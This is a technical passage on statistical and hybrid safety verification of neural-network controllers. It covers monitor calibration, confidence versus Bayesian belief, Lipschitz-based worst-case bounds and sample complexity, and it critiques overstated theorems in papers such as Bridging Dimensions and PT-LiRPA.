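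In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a monitor gives a random safe case a higher output than a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Overconfidence means overestimating safety, and is measured over ten ranges of output.

| Monitor | Car: ranking score | Car: overconfidence | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions or state only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
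| Dynamics only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but its output could still be 18 percentage points too high. The weighted average did badly because a high output for one assumption can offset a low output for the other. Logistic regression was the least overconfident, but it needs data in which both monitors run together, so separate teams cannot build and calibrate their monitors independently.

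Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the vehicle, the product went from being overconfident by 0.18 to being conservative by a margin of 0.08. For the car, recalibration made almost no difference, because the dynamics monitor became more overconfident in its highest outputs. They suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. That seems right, since these measured frequencies carry no guarantee like the one β provides.

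### Confidence and degree of belief

Suppose a pipeline reports with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of a controller's initial states are unsafe. The confidence level means that a controller with more than 1% unsafe initial states would pass the test at most 0.1% of the time. The probability that this particular controller meets the 1% limit can differ from 99.9%, because it also depends on how many of the controllers the engineers submit exceed that limit.

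Suppose a good controller has no unsafe initial states, and just over 1% of a bad controller's initial states are unsafe. A bad controller passes 688 runs with a probability of about 0.1%. If the engineers submit 1,000 bad controllers for every good one, roughly one of each passes, so a "safe" verdict is right about half the time. If only one controller in ten is bad, a "safe" verdict from the same test at the same confidence level is right about 99.99% of the time.

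For any mix of controllers, the chance that a controller is wrongly declared "safe" is at most β. Once a controller has been declared "safe", the chance that the verdict is wrong is therefore at most β divided by the share of controllers that pass. If β is 0.1% and an assessor expects half the controllers to pass, the assessor can put that chance at no more than 0.2%.

A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test results to give a posterior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and that a complete prior often contains unjustified assumptions.

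Ghosh and Duggirala's test shows how easily the two kinds of probability get mixed up. The test is meant to show that a candidate set contains the reachable set for at least a share c of the possible systems, starting from a prior in which every share is equally likely. After K successes in a row, the posterior probability that the share is below c is c^(K+1). They call their error probability a "type I error", but that term means the probability that a set whose share is below c passes the test, which is at most c^K. For c = 0.99 and K = 460, both are about 1%. A different prior would change the posterior probability but not c^K. Their printed formula also applies the prior twice and gives 50% in this example, so it errs on the cautious side.

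In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. The method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives explicit formulas for the probability that the next m runs are free of failure.

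Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure probability per run is at most 0.0001, and has no view about the remaining 10%. After 1,000 clean runs, the formula gives a chance of at least 88.1% that the next 1,000 are clean too. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% at a failure probability of 0.00082. Much higher values would lower the chance less, because such a system would probably have failed in the first 1,000 runs.

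That prior is the worst only for this claim. If the assessor asks for the expected failure probability instead, the worst prior puts the 10% at about 0.00114. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives examples of assessments that are wrong because they use the worst prior from another claim.

These calculations also assume independent runs. Simulations from random starting points can satisfy this, but successive miles on a road may not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. According to Salako and Muhammad, even small departures from independence can change the result significantly. Retraining a controller is also a problem, because the old runs tested a different system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical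 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for reusing evidence after such a change, but they need assumptions about the improvement or a prior belief that the software has no faults.

Confidence that a system has no faults supports stronger predictions than confidence that its failure rate is low. If the assessor is 90% sure that the system can never fail, the worst-case chance of another 1,000 runs without failure rises from 88.1% to 97.4%, and the chance that it never fails is at least 90%. By contrast, a system with a 0.0001 probability of failure on each run has almost no chance of completing a million runs without failing.

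*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls such a system "possibly perfect". The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other is much simpler and uses no software.

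Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails when the plant needs it, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. If both numbers are known, the chance that the whole system fails is at most p_A × p_B. This is because the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, and a failure of the complex channel on one occasion doesn't change p_B.

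But assessors do not know these numbers, and their beliefs about them may be linked. For example, a failure of the complex channel might lead an assessor to suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability C for faults common to both and use C + p_A × p_B, with the assessors' estimates for p_A and p_B. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C.

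They also cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for assessors who can only state confidence in each number. Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Adding the 5% and 10% doubts again uses the union bound, this time on beliefs.

A belief in perfection needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Rushby list as evidence a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the implementation meets it, and tests without failures. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* adds operating experience with earlier, similar systems. A proof alone is not enough because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection.

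The sound part of a hybrid pipeline may also be wrong, because its specification may omit a hazard or its software may contain a bug. β accounts for neither possibility. If assessors put the chance of such a fault at one in a thousand, collecting enough samples to reduce β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ hardly changes the chance of a false "safe" result.

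## From most initial states to every initial state

After 1,000 clean runs of the braking cart, the engineers know with 99.9999% confidence that at most 1.37% of starting positions have a deviation above the largest one they observed. The deviation from those positions could be arbitrarily large. The engineers need two more premises to limit it.

Two conditions extend the claim from most initial states to every initial state. The first is a Lipschitz constant L for the deviation, meaning that the deviations at two positions a distance r apart differ by at most Lr. The second is a sampling distribution without gaps, meaning that a random run starts within r of any given position with probability at least g(r), where g(r) is positive for every r > 0. For uniform sampling between 0 and 1, g(r) = r, because the probability is lowest at the two ends, where nearby positions lie on one side only.

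Let M be the largest observed deviation, and suppose that some position x* has a deviation above M + Lr. Moving away from x* by at most r lowers the deviation by at most Lr, so every position within r of x* has a deviation above M. Together these positions have probability at least g(r). But the two-layer claim leaves a probability of at most ε for all positions with deviations above M, so g(r) cannot exceed ε. Hence, with the same confidence as before,

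deviation at every x ≤ M + L · g⁻¹(ε).

This is a worst-case claim that holds with a given confidence. For the cart, the deviation rises by 0.48 metres over 0.0006 metres, so L = 800. With ε = 1.37%, the extra term is 800 × 0.0137, or about 11 metres, which is too large to be useful. The cart has 0.10 metres of clearance and a usual deviation of 0.02 metres, so the extra term can be at most 0.08 metres, and ε must be 0.0001. The zero-failure rule then requires about 138,000 runs.

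The premise about sampling is as necessary as L, because without it the samples may avoid the stretch of track that contains the spike.

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) proves a general version of this bound. It compares a scenario program, which minimises an objective subject to constraints at sampled values only, with the robust program, which imposes the constraints at all values. If some solution satisfies all constraints with some margin, then with confidence 1−β the robust program's optimal value exceeds the scenario program's by at most a fixed multiple of L · g⁻¹(ε). The sampled solution may still violate a robust constraint by up to L · g⁻¹(ε), so engineers who want safety must tighten the constraints by that amount before they optimise. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022)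 also needs Lipschitz continuity to relate violation probabilities to the robust optimum.

### Covering the initial set

The argument above bounds a single number, the largest deviation. To learn the shape of a whole reachable set, the engineers need a sample near every initial state, and a covering argument shows how many runs that takes. Divide the initial set into K cells, each at most r across and each with probability at least q. All N runs miss a given cell with probability at most (1−q)^N, which is below e^(−qN). By the union bound, they miss at least one cell with probability below K · e^(−qN). This is at most β if

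N ≥ (1/q) · (ln K + ln(1/β)).

Then every initial state shares a cell with a sampled state, and the outcomes from the two states differ by at most Lr. For the cart, cells 0.0001 wide give K = 10,000 and q = 0.0001, so the engineers need about 230,000 runs.

If they can choose where the runs start, they do far better with a grid. They can space the starting positions a distance h apart, with the first and last h/2 from the ends. Every position is then within h/2 of a grid point, so the true maximum is at most the largest observed deviation plus Lh/2. This bound is not probabilistic, so it supports a worst-case claim if L is correct.

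With 1,000 runs, h = 0.001 and the grid adds 800 × 0.0005 = 0.40 metres to the bound. Even if every run had a deviation of 0.02 metres, the bound would be 0.42 metres, far beyond the clearance. The engineers therefore cannot certify the cart, which is correct because it does crash from some positions. With 5,000 runs, the grid adds only 0.08 metres. A cart without the spike would then pass, and for the actual cart several grid points would land in the crash band. The 138,000 random runs are more than 27 times as many.

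Random samples can also support a claim without β if the engineers record where each run started. They can then measure the largest gap between starting positions. If every position on the track is within 0.0001 of a starting position, the samples are known to cover the track, so the claim doesn't depend on how likely that coverage was.

*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid inside a sound verification tool. It replaces the controller with a polynomial and bounds the difference between the two. To do this, it derives a Lipschitz constant L from the network's weights, as the method by Xiang and colleagues does, and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of every grid cell. For a precision δ, it cuts each input range of width w into L · w · √m / δ slices, rounded up, where m is the number of inputs. With L = 10, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the grid has about 2 million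 cells for two inputs and 16 trillion for four. On one benchmark with a ReLU controller, the method took 53 minutes, against 41 seconds for Sherlock, which handles only ReLU networks.

The error formula in *ReachNN* assumes that the polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the network. This is true for one input, but with several inputs the polynomial can be steeper. For example, the function "distance from the origin" in two dimensions has a slope of 1, but the lowest-degree polynomial of this kind for it has a slope of √2 at the origin. Multiplying the grid term by (1+√m)/2, where m is the number of inputs, repairs the proof and increases that term by 21% for two inputs.

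A constant for the whole closed loop is harder to find than one for the network alone. Multiplying the bounds for each step together gives a valid constant, but over the 500 steps of the cart-pole benchmark, a factor of 1.01 per step grows to about 145 and a factor of 1.1 to about 5 × 10²⁰. If the controller switches abruptly between two actions, there may be no finite constant.

### The cost in many dimensions

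If the cart's initial state had six components instead of one, with the same L and the same clearance, a grid with 5,000 points along each axis would have about 1.6 × 10²² points. Liu and colleagues examine to what extent such growth is unavoidable when estimating a reachable set from the endpoints of random trajectories.

They make four assumptions about a loop with n state variables:

- The initial set is bounded and has the volume of a ball of radius R.
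- A ball of radius r₀ fits inside the initial set against every point of its boundary, which rules out thin spikes and cusps.
- The speed and direction of motion are L-Lipschitz in the state, so two trajectories are at most e^(LT) times as far apart after time T as at the start.
- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the initial set.

Taken literally, the second assumption excludes boxes, the usual initial sets in verification, because no ball fits into a corner. This matters little for the upper bound, because its proof requires only that at least 1/2ⁿ of the volume of any small ball centered at a point of the initial set lies inside the set. This is also true at the corner of a box.

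The upper bound is a covering argument. Every endpoint has an initial state behind it, and all initial states within r · e^(−LT) of that one end within r of the endpoint. A random trajectory therefore ends within r of any given reachable state with probability at least ρ · (r / (2R e^(LT)))ⁿ. Covering the reachable set with balls of radius r/2 and applying the union bound gives a sufficient number of samples:

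N ≥ (1/ρ) · (4 e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ · [ln((8 e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/δ)].

With probability at least 1−δ, every reachable state then lies within r of a sampled endpoint. Bounding the full Hausdorff distance also requires knowing how far the estimated set extends beyond the true one, which depends on how the estimate is built.

For the lower bound, Liu and colleagues construct two loops that are hard to tell apart. In both, every state moves away from the origin at the maximum rate, and the initial set is a ball with a small hole in it. The loops differ only in the position of the hole, which has grown to a radius of just over 2r by time T. An estimate accurate to within r must put the hole in the right place, but the samples reveal the place only if one of them falls where the other loop has its hole. It follows that if

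N < (e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ / 2ⁿ⁺¹ · ln(1/(2δ)),

every estimator has an error above r on at least one permitted loop with probability greater than δ.

For n = 6, LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.01, a sample has about a one in 6.3 million chance of landing in the telling region, and the lower bound is about 12.3 million samples. With uniform sampling, the upper bound is about 6 × 10¹³ samples, nearly five million times the lower bound. Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. That is correct for the dependence on r in a fixed dimension, but the constants also differ by a factor of 2^(3n+1), which grows exponentially with n.

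The lower bound limits how tight an estimate can be, so its consequences for safety are narrower than its wording suggests. An estimate that fills in both possible holes has an error above r, but it contains every reachable state and so could never produce a false "safe". The theorem also treats the initial set as unknown, whereas someone verifying a controller normally specifies that set and would know where the hole was. The factor e^(nLT) is a worst case over all permitted loops. Liu and colleagues point out that for a particular loop, the relevant quantity is how much the dynamics expand volumes, and a stabilising controller can keep that expansion small.

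In their experiments on a simple system that stretches the initial set in one direction, the error grew with the horizon and shrank with the sample size, roughly in line with the bounds. In another test, they lowered the sampling density towards the edge of a disc. After a million samples, the mean error of one estimator was 0.007 with uniform sampling, 0.06 when the density fell with the square of the distance to the edge, and 0.18 when it fell with the fourth power. All three distributions could produce samples in every part of the disc, so a positive density is not enough without a lower limit above zero.

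The simulations also included robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. According to the fitted curves, halving the error took about 12 times as many uniform samples in four dimensions and about 65 times as many in eight. The error grew slowly with the horizon because the controller kept the trajectories close together.

The lower bound applies only to independent samples, so Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive method, which moves new starting points towards the edges of the endpoints seen so far. With 3,000 samples, it cut the error by 39% for the two-link arm and 31% for the four-link arm. With very few samples, it sometimes did worse than random sampling. They conclude that targeted sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Over the range they tested, however, their own slopes are a little more favourable than that conclusion.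 Halving the error with the adaptive method took about 7 times as many samples in four dimensions and 23 times as many in eight.

### Padding a convex hull

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, settle for less than the exact shape. They simulate M trajectories, take the convex hull of the endpoints (the smallest convex set that contains them) and pad it by a distance ε. Because the hull fills in holes and dents, they argue that it is enough to sample near the boundary of the initial set. If D balls of radius ε/(2L) cover that boundary, and a sample falls within ε/(2L) of any given boundary point with probability at least Λ, their theorem states that the padded hull contains the whole reachable set with probability at least

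1 − D · (1−Λ)^M.

This would be a worst-case claim that holds with a stated confidence and needs few samples. In an experiment with a two-dimensional loop and a small ReLU controller, 1,400 samples on the boundary of a square were calculated to be enough for ε = 0.02 and a confidence of 99.99%.

The theorem does not hold for every Lipschitz map. Its proof assumes that each point on the boundary of the reachable set comes from a point on the boundary of the initial set. The braking cart is a counterexample. Its initial set runs from 0 to 1, so the boundary consists of two points, and the deviation is 0.02 metres at both. If 21 samples are drawn at random from these two points, the formula with ε = 0.01 gives confidence above 99.9999% that every deviation lies between 0.01 and 0.03 metres, but the deviation reaches 0.50 metres at the spike at 0.7.

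The missing condition holds when the controller acts continuously and the loop's state follows a smooth differential equation. Two trajectories of such a loop never merge, so interior states stay interior. A controller that acts in steps can send two states to the same place, so the condition needs checking. Covering the whole initial set avoids this check but requires more samples. For the square in the experiment, the same formula gives about 52,000 instead of 1,400.

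The figure of 1,400 samples also depends on L = 1, which Lew and colleagues chose because the controller stabilises the loop. Trajectories of a stable loop eventually settle, but two of them can move apart first. Without control, one step of this system can multiply the distance between two states by 1.62. If the true constant were 2, the boundary calculation would give about 2,900 samples. Lew and colleagues suggest computing a valid constant with a formal method, so that it would be proved rather than assumed.

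### Lipschitz constants estimated from samples

Engineers can't derive L for a black box because they don't have its weights or equations. Estimating L from the steepest slope between sampled points can give a value that is far too small, as it did for the flawed toy network. There is about a 30% chance that all 1,000 of the cart's runs miss the spike, in which case the steepest observed slope is zero. The engineers would then add nothing to the observed maximum and report "safe", having replaced an unproved maximum with an unproved L.

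More sophisticated statistics don't remove this difficulty. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that one can construct a lower confidence bound for the Lipschitz constant, but not an upper one unless every point has been sampled. The reason, given in *Functions with average smoothness* (2020), is that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large while the function is nearly flat everywhere else. Extreme value theory, which some methods use to estimate the ranges of neurons, can extrapolate from the largest observed slopes, but only by assuming that the unseen slopes resemble the observed ones.

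Positive results therefore need a further assumption. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that an estimate from n uniform samples falls short by more than a margin δ. The bound is 3 · exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where d is the number of inputs and κ is a constant that depends on d. For six inputs and δ = 0.1, δ^(2d−1) is 10⁻¹¹, so n must be on the order of 10¹¹/κ before the bound falls below 1. Because κ depends only on d, the bound cannot account for arbitrarily narrow spikes, so the theorem's regularity assumption has to exclude them.

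*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also shows that estimating the Lipschitz constant from random points gets harder as the dimension grows, for any function. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower bounds on the number of samples needed, with and without noise. The estimator in that paper converges to the true constant, but convergence alone supports only an asymptotic claim.

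Lew and colleagues give the clearest example of the extra premise. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it has finitely many gradients. If there are P pieces and the smallest fills a fraction v of the input set, then the largest of M randomly sampled gradients is a valid Lipschitz constant with probability at least 1 − P(1−v)^M. The cart's deviation is also piecewise linear, with four pieces, the narrowest 0.0006 wide, so about 25,000 sampled gradients would give a correct L with 99.9999% confidence. But to do this calculation, the engineers would have to know that no piece is narrower than 0.0006, which means already knowing how narrow a spike can be. Formal tools can enumerate a network's pieces, but only with access to its weights.

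### The dispute over removing the probabilities

In their 2025 paper on the holdout method, Dietrich and colleagues argue that removing the two probabilities from a two-layer claim is rarely worthwhile. They concede that objecting to these probabilities is reasonable, since conventional control theory offers certainty as long as the model is accurate.

Their first argument is about the number of samples. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L is positive, meaning unsafe, on at most a fraction ε of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. It can still have a cone-shaped peak of height L · ε^(1/d). In six dimensions with ε = 1%, the peak can be 0.46L high, and reducing ε to one in a million only lowers this to 0.1L. Guaranteeing that no peak exceeds γ takes on the order of (L/γ)^d samples. A classical result from optimisation gives the same order for any algorithm that learns about the function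 only by evaluating it, even if it picks its points adaptively. Unlike the lower bound by Liu and colleagues, this one applies even when the initial set is known exactly.

Their second argument is that a valid Lipschitz constant is often enough to compute a conventional over-approximation without any randomness, and that requiring one gives up the main advantage of sampling, which is that it works on systems nobody can analyse. From this they draw a third conclusion, that removing one layer of probability takes about as much data and knowledge as removing both. For the cart with L = 800, for example, the worst-case claim with confidence took 138,000 random runs, and the worst-case claim with no probability attached took 5,000 chosen ones. The version with confidence is useful mainly when engineers cannot choose the starting states, for instance because they are working from recorded data.

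Liu and colleagues call geometric accuracy "arguably necessary" in safety-critical settings, because a low-probability region can still contain the states that matter. Lew and colleagues give the example of a drone that carries packages and should never hit an obstacle, for any payload mass in the permitted range. If nobody knows how often each mass will occur, a fraction ε of masses has no clear meaning.

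These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Dietrich and colleagues show that certainty is hard to obtain, but a weaker claim is still not enough when the requirement covers every state. Needing certainty also does not mean that samples can provide it.

The exponential number of evaluations is also a worst case over all functions with a given L. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz showed that the number needed to find a particular function's maximum and certify it to accuracy ε is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)^d over the domain. Regions where the function is far below its maximum therefore need few evaluations. A flat function needs the most, because a peak could be anywhere. Safety engineers can likewise space their runs widely where the margin is large and closely where it is small.

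All these lower bounds assume that the only information is a Lipschitz constant and a list of evaluated points. A set computation uses the system's equations, which is how Shen and Chou could handle 72 state variables. Liu and colleagues hope to reduce the number of samples with similar knowledge, such as conservation of energy or a proof that trajectories get closer together. For a true black box, a grid is practical when one or two initial quantities vary and the engineers can justify L on physical grounds. When six or more vary, they will usually have to use knowledge of the system's internals or accept a two-layer claim.

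## Published results stated more strongly than their evidence

Published theorems about hybrid methods are sometimes stronger than their proofs support. Three papers give enough detail to identify where the stated claim goes beyond the evidence and how much of the claim is still supported. Three cases are enough to show some kinds of overstatement, but too few to show how common they are. A gap in a proof also doesn't show that the system under study is unsafe.

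### Image-based controllers and their small stand-ins

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, set out to verify controllers that steer from camera images. The controller for their pendulum takes an image of 64 × 64 pixels and an angular velocity, and has ten convolutional layers, which puts it out of reach of closed-loop tools. Their method works around this as follows:

1. Train one or more small networks to imitate the image-based controller. They read the state directly and have two layers of 20 neurons.
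2. Use POLAR, a sound tool, to compute the reachable tube of the loop with a small controller in place of the real one.
3. Run both loops from 60 random initial states. For each state, record the largest distance between the two trajectories at any time step.
4. Take the 58th smallest distance as the margin. This is the conformal bound for α = 0.05.
5. Widen the tube by the margin, and report "safe" if the widened tube ends inside the goal set.

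A second version measures the distance between the two controllers' actions and widens the range of control actions at every step instead.

In the May 2024 version, Theorem 1 states that the widened tube contains the whole reachable tube of the image-based loop with probability at least 1−α. The proof starts, correctly, from the statement that the two trajectories from one fresh initial state stay within the margin of each other with probability at least 1−α. It then asserts that if "any" trajectory has this property, the set of all trajectories has it too. This does not follow, because the first statement is about a single random trajectory and the reachable tube contains every trajectory.

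The theorem fails in a one-step example. Suppose a cart starts at a position x drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The small controller moves it to 0, and the image-based controller leaves it at x. The distance between the two outcomes is x, so the margin is the 58th smallest of 60 uniform draws from [0, 1]. The widened set ends at this margin, which is below 1 with probability 1, while the true reachable set extends to 1. The probability that the widened set contains the true reachable set is therefore zero, rather than the 95% or more stated in the theorem.

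The calibration runs already show that the margin does not cover every initial state. Unless there are ties, the 59th and 60th distances exceed it, so the trajectories from two of the sampled initial states drift farther apart than the margin. The widened tube may still contain the real loop's tube, because a state of the real loop only has to lie near some state in the small controller's tube, and over-approximation makes that tube larger than it needs to be. The proof does not use this slack, which depends on the system and the tool.

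The evidence supports only the marginal claim that Hashemi and colleagues prove for their surrogates, which is that one new run stays inside the widened tube with probability at least 95%, averaged over calibration samples.

The proof for the action-based version makes the same jump from one trajectory to all. It also requires engineers to compare the two controllers using the image-based controller's actions along its own trajectory. The formal definition and the pseudocode differ, but both include these actions. The running text, taken literally, describes images from the small controller's trajectories instead. A bound measured on those trajectories doesn't limit what the image-based controller does in the states it visits.

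### Sixty-four regions and forty thousand cells

One small network rarely imitates the image-based controller well everywhere, so Geng and colleagues divide the initial set into regions and train several networks. They state in Theorem 4 that the combined tube contains the whole reachable tube with the same probability, 1−α. The proof joins the statements about each region with a union ("or"). As written, it shows that at least one region's tube lies inside its widened version, but the theorem requires this for every region.

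The pendulum example uses a separately calibrated margin in each of 64 regions. Even if the 95% figure held for each region's whole tube, with independent calibration samples the guaranteed chance that all 64 statements are true would be only 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. The marginal claim needs no correction, because if a fresh run stays inside its tube with probability 95% whichever region it starts in, it does so with probability 95% overall.

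The final output is a list of initial states declared safe. Theorem 3 states that all of them are truly safe with probability at least 1−α. The proof relies on the regions being independent, but the probabilities of independent regions multiply, so the probability that all the states are safe falls as the number of regions grows.

Each margin also covers a square 0.25 wide, while the final verdicts apply to cells 0.01 wide, 625 to a square. A margin that fails for 5% of a square could fail for every state in about 31 cells. A verdict on one of those cells would then have no statistical support, even though the margin is valid for the square as a whole.

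The data do support the claim that a random state from the whole initial set is both verified and unsafe with probability at most 5%, because a run that starts in a verified cell and misses the goal must have had a distance above the margin. Users who start only from verified cells have to divide this 5% by the share of cells that the method verifies. With several small controllers and the trajectory-based margin, this share was about 29% for the pendulum, so up to about 17% of verified states could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. With one small controller and the action-based margin, the share was about 2%, so the guarantee would hold even if every verified state were unsafe.

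The measured results are far better than that. Geng and colleagues simulated ten runs from each cell and counted the cell as truly safe if all ten reached the goal. The table compares the versions that use several small controllers with a purely statistical method that had the same data. Precision is the share of verified cells that are truly safe.

| System | Statistics only: safe cells verified / precision | Trajectory margin: safe cells verified / precision | Action margin: safe cells verified / precision |
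|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% / 0.9998 | 79.4% / 0.9985 | 40.5% / 0.9997 |
| Mountain car | 46.9% / 0.9916 | 72.1% / 0.9793 | 26.6% / 1.0000 |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% / 1.0000 | 74.5% / 1.0000 | 72.4% / 1.0000 |

The trajectory-based version verified more of the safe cells than statistics alone in all three systems, which is a good argument for combining the two kinds of reasoning. Including the versions with one small controller, precision ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. The paper treats α = 0.05 as setting a minimum precision of 0.95, and every result met it. But Theorem 3 states that, with probability 95%, no cell is wrongly verified. In seven of the twelve hybrid results, precision was below 1, so at least one verified cell contained a simulated failure. Seven such results out of twelve are hard to reconcile with a 5% failure probability, even though the results share data and aren't independent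 tests.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though this doesn't affect the theorems. For the cart-pole, 625 regions with 60 runs each make 37,500 runs, but the paper gives 76,800. The stated grids contain 1,400 cells for the mountain car and 5,000 for the cart-pole, a tenth of the numbers in the text. One mountain-car result lists a precision of 0.9999, but the other rates given imply about 0.96.

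In their limitations paragraph, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on random samples "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". They suggest that a solver might one day compare the two controllers exhaustively. A margin proved for every initial state would supply the missing premise and make the widened tube sound.

An easier repair is to replace the claim about every state with a probabilistic one. Once the list of verified cells is fixed, 59 new runs from random states in those cells, all successful, would give 95% confidence that at most 5% of the states in them are unsafe. The paper used far more simulations than this for scoring.

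### Sampled ranges inside a network verifier

PT-LiRPA, the method by Marzari and colleagues, bounds a single network's output over a box of inputs. A closed-loop tool has to do the same for the controller at every time step. Most of the paper's tests use image classifiers, though some use networks that give turn advice to aircraft. For the classifiers, the output is positive if the classification is correct, and the goal is to show that it stays positive for every small change to the image.

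Linear bound propagation tools such as CROWN need a range [l, u] for the input z of every ReLU. If the range includes both signs, the tool bounds the ReLU from above with the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). A narrower range gives a lower line and a tighter result. Sound tools have to over-approximate these ranges, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Marzari and colleagues instead run random inputs from the input box through the network and use the smallest and largest values observed at each neuron as its range.

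Their toy network has two inputs, with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and two hidden layers:

a₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

output = −2 · ReLU(4a₁ − 2a₂) + ReLU(2a₁ + a₂)

The true minimum is −33, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −56, and CROWN improves this to −42. With ranges from 10,000 random inputs, the same procedure gives −34.4.

Most of the improvement comes from one neuron. Interval propagation gives 4a₁ − 2a₂ an upper bound of 28, but the expression never exceeds 22, and the largest sampled value was 21.9. Given the exact ranges of all the neurons, CROWN would produce a sound bound of −34.55, only 0.15 below the sampled result. The sampled result is still below the true minimum because the straight lines make the bound loose.

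Marzari and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 states that, with probability at least ψ over the samples, the linear lower bound holds for at least a fraction R of the inputs in the box. The logic is sound because it treats each input separately. If every neuron's value for a given input lies in its estimated range, every linear bound on a ReLU is valid for that input, and so the final bound is too. If each of m neurons leaves its range for at most a fraction (1−R)/m of the inputs, at most a fraction 1−R of the inputs is affected in total. One line of the proof incorrectly gives a slope as at least 1 when it is below 1, but the inequality that line is meant to justify is true.

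### How many inputs the ranges need

The error in Theorem 3.4 is in the number of samples. For a single neuron, the paper states that the range between the smallest and largest of n sampled values covers at least a fraction R of inputs with probability 1 − Rⁿ. That formula applies to one end of the range, for example to the share of inputs that stay below the largest sampled value. Inputs can also fall below the smallest one. For both ends together, the probability is

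1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n−1)Rⁿ.

For R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives a sample size of 4,603. Under the two-sided formula, 4,603 samples give only 94.4% confidence, and 99% confidence requires 6,636 samples.

The toy example also uses 10,000 samples per neuron, fewer than the 23,948 that the paper's own rule requires for four hidden neurons, R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99. With 10,000 samples, the rule gives a confidence of 71%, and even this is too high because of the one-sided formula.

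The rule assumes a separate sample for each neuron, while the algorithm feeds one sample through the whole network. This mismatch matters little because a union bound gives almost the same result without assuming independence.

For large networks, the rule needs more samples than the experiments use. One image benchmark has 45,000 neurons, and the experiments use 350,000 samples. The rule divides the permitted failures among the neurons, and each neuron's share is so small that the rule cannot guarantee any positive coverage at 99% confidence, even with the one-sided formula.

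A direct test would avoid the problem. If the network's output is positive for 4,603 random inputs, the zero-failure rule gives 99% confidence that it is positive for at least 99.9% of the box. The required number of inputs doesn't depend on how many neurons the network has. Engineers who need a linear bound for a closed-loop calculation could compute one from sampled ranges and then test it on fresh inputs in the same way.

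Marzari and colleagues call their Theorem 3.4 a weak guarantee because it allows exceptions and doesn't limit how large they are. They add two theorems to extend the claim to every input.

### The volume argument at a corner

Theorem 3.5 uses a Lipschitz constant L. If a sampled input lies within Δ/L of the input where a neuron's value is lowest, the sampled minimum is within Δ of the true one. The theorem states that this happens with probability at least

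1 − exp(−n · (Δ/L)^d · c_d),

where d is the number of inputs and c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The formula treats the volume of the small ball around the lowest point as the probability of hitting it. This is wrong in two ways. The probability is the ball's share of the box, so one has to divide by the volume of the box. And if the lowest point is a corner, only a fraction 1/2^d of the ball lies inside.

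In the toy network, for example, the first neuron's value is 2x₁ + x₂, which has a minimum of −5 at a corner of the box. L is √5, and the box has an area of 16. For 10,000 samples, the theorem gives a 99% probability that the sampled minimum is within 0.027 of −5. Only inputs in a small triangle at that corner give values this low, and the true probability that at least one sample falls in the triangle is 11%. The sampled minimum in the paper's example was −4.96, which is outside the theorem's range.

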